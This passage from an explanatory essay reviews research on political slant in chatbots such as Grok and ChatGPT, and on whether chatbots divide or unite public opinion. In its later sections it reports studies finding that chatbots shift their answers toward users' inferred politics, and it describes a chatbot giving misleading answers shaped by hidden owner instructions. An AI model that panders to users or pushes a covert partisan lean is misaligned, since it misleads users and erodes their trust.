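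林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, reports results from Convovo's published data. When GPT-6.1 Sol chose a major-party candidate, it chose the Democrat in 1,082 of 1,111 answers (97%). Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 952 of 1,038 (92%). These percentages exclude the models' many refusals. Out of each model's 1,437 answers, the shares are 75% and 66%.

| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 (75%) | 86 (6%) |
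| Republican | 29 (2%) | 952 (66%) |
| Refusal | 313 (22%) | 375 (26%) |
| Independent or other | 13 (1%) | 24 (2%) |

This is still a very large difference, and predictions of the winner can't explain it, because both models were given the same races and neither party wins nine-tenths of American elections.

The Post and Convovo tested different versions of Grok, which might be enough to explain why their results conflict. The Times had already shown, by rerunning xAI's prompts, that a few lines of instructions could reverse an answer, and xAI had time to change much more than that between Grok 4.3 and 4.7.

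The form of the question probably matters at least as much. A model that leans very slightly toward the Republican in every race will name the Republican every time if it has to choose, but a reader may not notice the lean if the model can discuss both candidates. Convovo's 92% therefore shows that Grok's lean was consistent, but not that it was strong. Questions about issues may also produce a different lean from questions about candidates. A model could argue for the left-leaning position on health care and still recommend Republicans, much as Grok moved left on social issues and right on economic ones in July 2025.

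Retrieval is the third possible explanation. Convovo ran another test with search turned off and the candidates' names and parties supplied. Grok refused all three times it was asked in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT in only 43. Grok's Republican picks evidently depended on the set-up. But Convovo had changed two things at once, so the refusals might be due to the missing search results or to the party labels, which could make a model refuse a question as too political.

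Convovo also noticed that each request to Grok contained about 1,240 tokens (small chunks of text) that Convovo hadn't written and couldn't read or remove. These may only be technical instructions for using the search tool, but it would be unwise to assume so after the events of 2025.

### What ordinary users receive

Convovo tested the chatbots through programming interfaces, which most people never use. When it put the same question to the ChatGPT and Grok apps, both refused to choose. OpenAI replied that such tests don't represent the experience of using ChatGPT.

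Independent evidence supports OpenAI on this. Just before the midterms, researchers had 160 Americans ask ChatGPT election questions from their own accounts. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Convovo's results matter more for products that other companies build on these models, where the apps' restrictions may not apply.

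The same researchers also tested whether ChatGPT's memory of past conversations changes the slant of its answers. Each participant asked the questions twice with memory on and twice with it off, and two AI judges rated the slant of every answer on a seven-point scale. With memory on, the answers moved toward the participant's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant amount. The researchers attribute the shift to what the answers emphasized, since sources and tone barely changed. The shift is far smaller than the gap Convovo created between Grok and GPT, but if it grows, Democrats and Republicans could receive different answers from the same chatbot.

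Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups* uses questions closer to those an undecided voter might ask. Every day the project gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok identical questions in which a voter names the issue they care about most and asks which candidate fits best. At least one of the four chatbots named a different candidate 42% of the time. Some of that disagreement is probably random, since a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. On one question, from an Alaskan who wanted to limit oil and gas drilling, all four recommended the same Democrat for governor. When a voter states a priority, the task is closer to looking up the candidates' positions, which leaves less room for a model's own political lean.

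The picks also didn't favour one party overall. Together, the four chatbots leaned more Republican than the polls in the Senate races in Alaska, Iowa and Maine, and more Democratic in the Ohio Senate race and the Alaska governor's race. The comparison with polls is imperfect because the chatbots' picks depend on which priorities the questions mention.

### Musk's complaint about his rivals

The audits partly support Musk's complaint that rival chatbots lean left. OpenAI's models leaned left in the Post's test and in Convovo's, as they had in Rozado's, and a Stanford and Dartmouth study of perceived slant had similar results. The complaint fits Google's Gemini less well. Gemini usually gave both sides, which is closer to the neutrality Musk promised in 2023 than anything the Post found in Grok.

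None of these audits tested Musk's larger accusation, that political correctness makes chatbots say false things. They measured which side an answer favoured, not whether it was true. A one-sided answer can be accurate, and Grok's answers on "white genocide" in May 2025 were misleading even though they presented two sides.

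## Whether people sort themselves by chatbot and change their minds

The differences that auditors measured between Grok and its rivals can divide the public only if enough people choose chatbots that match their politics and believe the answers. In the spring of 2026, several writers instead expected convergence, in which people of different politics come to hold more similar beliefs because chatbots give them similar answers.

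### The case for convergence

The philosopher Dan Williams called large language models, the systems behind chatbots, a "technocratising force" in "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion" (March 3, 2026). He argued that social media had moved influence over public opinion from experts to ordinary people, and he expects chatbots to move some of it back. Williams was building on "Pro-social media", an essay by the journalist Dylan Matthews that compared chatbots with American television in the 1960s, when three networks gave most of the country much the same news.

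Part of the argument is that very few companies can make these systems. Demsas (2026) points out in *Are you there Grok?*, an essay for the magazine The Argument, that only the largest companies and states can afford the hardware. The leading companies also train on overlapping text, in which newspapers and academic publishers carry a lot of weight, and hire from the same few thousand researchers.

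In a passage quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, Williams adds a commercial reason. AI companies hope to profit by selling expert-level intelligence, and he says that goal "cuts against producing systems that deliver highly partisan, ideological, or misinformative content". Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) gives the example of a law firm, which won't pay for a model that gets case law wrong, even if the model is entertaining.

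Chatbots may also be better than experts at explaining things. Hvylya's *Anti-social media* summarizes Williams's view that they can answer each person's doubts without getting tired or condescending. People can also concede a point to a chatbot in private without losing status. In a 2024 experiment that Vox cites, believers in conspiracy theories revised their beliefs after debating a chatbot, and the changes lasted.

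These writers mostly cite Grok as evidence for their side. After an immigration agent killed Renee Good in Minneapolis in January 2026, Musk claimed that she had tried to run people over. When users asked Grok whether the video supported this, it answered that it did not. Matthews notes that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers. Demsas writes that Musk has been trying to turn Grok against mainstream liberal ideas "to little success". A study described in PsyPost's *Grok's views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branding* found that Grok and its rivals agreed on every factual statement but one, which concerned how quickly life is likely to arise on Earth-like planets.

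The evidence that chatbots agree is strongest on plain questions of fact, though, and doesn't extend to political choices. Chatbots that agree about what a video shows can still recommend opposite candidates, as Convovo's October test showed.

The commercial argument has a similar gap, because paying customers notice factual errors, but a law firm loses nothing if its model leans right on immigration. A company can also sell different versions to different customers, as xAI did when it left the public bot's instructions out of the Grok it sold to businesses.

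According to Hvylya, Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative" and says his main reason for believing it is his own heavy use of chatbots.

### Burn-Murdoch's calculation

John Burn-Murdoch tried to quantify chatbots' political influence in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, published in the Financial Times on March 28, 2026. He reported that every major chatbot nudged people away from extreme positions, with Grok pulling conversations toward the centre-right and GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pulling them toward the centre-left.

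No human beings changed their minds in this study. UnHerd explains that Burn-Murdoch had AI models play the part of survey respondents and discuss politics with the chatbots. He then calculated each respondent's new position as a weighted average:

new position = 0.8 × user's position + 0.2 × chatbot's position

Under this formula, anyone more extreme than the chatbot becomes more moderate by moving toward it. But when people choose chatbots by their politics, mild partisans can move further apart. Suppose opinion runs from −10 on the left to +10 on the right, with ChatGPT at −2 and Grok at +3. A committed liberal at −6 who uses ChatGPT moves to −5.2, and a committed conservative at +6 who uses Grok moves to +5.4, so the gap between them shrinks from 12 points to 10.6. But a mild liberal at −1 who uses ChatGPT moves to −1.2, and a mild conservative at +1 who uses Grok moves to +1.4, so their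 gap grows from 2 points to 2.6.

In general, under the formula, two people move closer together only if they start further apart than their chatbots are. Burn-Murdoch says his results hold after accounting for partisan differences in which chatbots people use, but his claim is about hardliners. He also reports that Grok pushes most people to the right and the other chatbots push them slightly to the left, which would move moderates apart if they choose chatbots that match their politics.

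UnHerd objects that the 20% weight has no good basis. Burn-Murdoch took it from research on models instructed to persuade people, which ordinary chatbots are not. This is a serious problem for his estimates of the size of the effects. UnHerd's other complaint, that he ignored chatbots' tendency to flatter users, is unfair because he also ran conversations in which the chatbot had information about the user's politics. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a blog post critical of the whole argument, instead concludes from the same data that each chatbot leans the way its owner's preferences would suggest. The post also argues that what Burn-Murdoch calls moderation is the marginalizing of unorthodox views, some of which may turn out to be right.

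### Who asks Grok

The argument that chatbots divide the public starts from the fact that owners can tune their products and users can choose among them. Anyone who thinks mainstream chatbots are "woke" has a reason to switch.

The best evidence that people sort themselves by chatbot comes from X, where users could tag either Grok or a bot from the AI search company Perplexity to check a post. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to the two bots from February to September 2025. Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Both bots worked on X, so the overall politics of X's users can't explain the difference. But dislike of Musk might, since a Democrat could avoid Grok because of its owner without ever comparing the two bots' answers.

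The bots' answers differed less than their audiences did. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time and contradicted each other, with one calling a claim true and the other false, 13.6% of the time. The remaining third fell in between. Vox reads this as a sign of convergence. One contradiction in seven is still a lot for questions of fact, though some of the contradictions are probably random.

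Renault and colleagues also found that both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often. Republicans mostly asked about posts by other Republicans, so Grok was hardly an echo chamber for many of those who chose it, because its answers would contradict their own side.

Grok's public bot on X was also not especially reliable. On a sample of 100 posts, its ratings matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's matched 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that the researchers used through the programming interface did about as well as the humans. The public bot may have done worse because of its instructions, or because it relied on posts from X.

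In *Grok in the Wild*, Mei, Wolfe and colleagues classified 41,735 interactions between X users and Grok from August to November 2025, allowing more than one category for each. About half involved a general request for information and 21.7% involved fact-checking. In 18.9% the user wanted support for an argument, and in 13.5% the user was arguing with Grok. Some users called it Musk's mouthpiece. Others said that the left or the mainstream media had captured it, often because it had rejected a conspiracy theory. The researchers saw little flattery from Grok, which often held its position when users pushed back.

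Few people see these exchanges. Half of Grok's replies had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours, while the posts that started the threads had a median of 39,304 views. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) also found small audiences in a sample of 169,137 requests from the spring of 2025. It reports that 76.8% of users called on Grok only once. That figure probably overstates the share of one-time users, because someone who asked ten times could easily appear only once in a random sample of replies.

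Grok may still have a larger indirect effect on X by displacing Community Notes, which lets users attach corrections to posts. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful, so notes need agreement across political lines. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* describes research by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who found that the numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below their projected trends in the three months after Grok's arrival. Bobek and colleagues see Grok as complementing Community Notes, not replacing it, but they compared which posts each system covered and didn't estimate what would have happened without Grok.

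### Whether people want a slanted chatbot

People may choose Grok for its reputation and still dislike slanted answers. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, of Dartmouth and Stanford, tested this in their perceived-slant study. More than 10,000 Americans rated the slant and quality of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions, such as whether to abolish the death penalty.

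Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that raters judged Grok the most left-slanted of the major models in a later round, held in late summer 2025 after xAI's July edits. This is most likely because the researchers tested Grok through the programming interface, without the public bot's instructions. The New York Times had found those instructions to be the main source of the public bot's rightward slant.

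Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw it in three of the five models that Hall compares by party. Partisan suspicion alone therefore doesn't explain Republican distrust of mainstream chatbots, and that distrust creates an opening for a conservative product.

The quality ratings suggest that demand for politically slanted chatbots may be small. Republicans and Democrats each liked answers slanted toward their own side better than the other party did. But Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave their highest ratings to answers that raters had judged unslanted. Hall concludes that Americans on the whole don't want a chatbot that echoes their politics.

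That is good evidence against the simplest account of fragmentation, in which people seek out bias. It is weaker evidence about which chatbots they will use. People may see an answer they agree with as neutral, so two people can both ask for neutrality and mean different things by it. Rating an answer also differs from choosing a product, which depends partly on price, habit and feelings about Elon Musk.

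### Whether the answers change minds

Jillian Fisher and colleagues at the University of Washington tested the effect of deliberately biased chatbots in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025). They assigned 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, to a chatbot with a liberal bias, a conservative bias or no added bias. Participants discussed obscure political topics with the chatbot and gave their opinions. In a second task, they played a mayor dividing spare money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services.

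People who used a biased model moved toward its position compared with people who used the neutral one, even when the bias ran against their own party. Participants who said they knew more about AI were somewhat less affected, though that relationship was weak.

The experiment shows that a chatbot's slant can influence people, but whether this divides them depends on who uses which chatbot. A conservative chatbot that moves Democrats right brings them closer to Republicans, but if only Republicans use it and move right, the gap widens. Fisher and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random, so their results are evidence of fragmentation only if people choose chatbots that share their politics. The experiment also used obscure topics such as covenant marriage, on which people rarely have firm views, and they are likely to move less on abortion or Donald Trump. The researchers measured opinions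 right after the conversation, not weeks later.

Renault and colleagues came closer to Grok's real situation in a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Fact-checks by chatbots made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their response depended on their party. Perplexity's name had no such effect. So Democrats and Republicans can respond differently to the same correction just because it carries Grok's name, even if xAI doesn't alter the content.

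A chatbot could also divide people by adapting to each of them. *AI Pandering* describes an audit in which AI models played users with different politics and talked with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users never stated their ideology, but both chatbots adjusted to it. The chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to liberal and conservative users.

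This is hard to reconcile with Burn-Murdoch's results, and with Mei and colleagues' finding that Grok did not readily yield to users on X. The length and privacy of the conversations may explain some of the conflict, since replies on X are short and public, while pandering builds up over several turns. Both Burn-Murdoch's study and the pandering audit used simulated users, so neither shows how chatbots affect people's beliefs. If pandering is common among real users, it threatens convergence more than Grok does, because ChatGPT also panders and people don't have to switch products to encounter it.

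### How much of this happens at all

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Grok's public use is tiny by comparison. Mei and colleagues counted an average of about 23,000 posts an hour calling on Grok, or some 3.9 million a week, in the late summer and autumn of 2025. ChatGPT users were already sending about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. The Grok count leaves out private conversations in its own app, but there would have to be thousands of times as many of those as public posts for Grok to match ChatGPT's volume.

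But Grok's use on X is much more political. Bobek and colleagues classified 38% of the exchanges in their sample as involving politics. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) found political content in only 3.9% of 4.30 million public conversations with chatbots, mostly ChatGPT. These conversations aren't a representative sample, and the figure was 18.7% among those that users had chosen to share by link. But even if only 3% of ChatGPT's messages were political, that would be more than 500 million a week, compared with roughly 1.5 million public requests to Grok.

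Most political use of ChatGPT is also fairly routine. In Zu's data, 64.7% of political messages sought information or an explanation, and only 9.4% expressed an opinion or made an argument. Many concerned practical matters such as government services and official documents. People who ask for information may be less alert to slant than people who want an argument, but there is little room for partisanship in an answer about how to appeal a benefits decision.

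Surveys differ on how many Americans use chatbots for politics. Hall and his co-authors estimate that one in five asks ChatGPT about politics. In October 2026 the Pew Research Center put the share using chatbots for election information at 8%. Pew's narrower question probably explains most of the difference, and it is closer to the kind of use that could affect a vote.

In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) doubt that AI will change public opinion much in either direction. They argue that most people follow little political news and that it is difficult to change opinion durably and on a large scale. They expect AI mainly to reinforce people's existing habits. Williams partly agrees, claiming an effect only "at the margin". He thinks changing immigration policy to suit voters would do far more to reduce right-wing populism than any change in the information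 environment.

The evidence so far favours the sceptics. The experiments show that chatbots can shift people's opinions when researchers have them use one, but no study has shown that the opinions of Grok's users have drifted away from those of ChatGPT's users over time. Small effects could still add up if chatbots become the normal way to look up political facts, and data from 2025 can't settle whether they will.

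### The order against "woke AI"

Governments can also influence whether chatbots diverge ideologically. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. In a passage Demsas quotes, the order states that ideological biases built into models "can distort the quality and accuracy of the output".

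The order could make chatbots more neutral. It covers only what the government buys, but if a company retrains its model to qualify, the change affects everyone who uses that model. Hall writes that pressure from policymakers and the public led Anthropic and OpenAI to publish studies of their own models' political bias. Both companies used their own models as judges. Hall considers this shaky because a biased model may fail to detect its own bias, and models' judgments of what is slanted often differ from those of ordinary Americans.

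The order could also push chatbots toward the administration's views, because it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out of AI and names no right-wing counterpart. Hall complains that the push for unbiased AI came without guidance on how to measure bias or avoid government censorship. A company that doesn't know what counts as bias will find it safest to avoid whatever the current government dislikes. Although Nyhan and colleagues have doubts about persuasion, they list state control over AI development among the areas where AI's political effects could be greatest, because a regime could embed its preferred narratives in the technology.

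If that happened, chatbots would converge on the government's version of events rather than the experts'. The order, read even-handedly, would also be awkward for xAI because of the instructions it wrote for the public Grok in July 2025.
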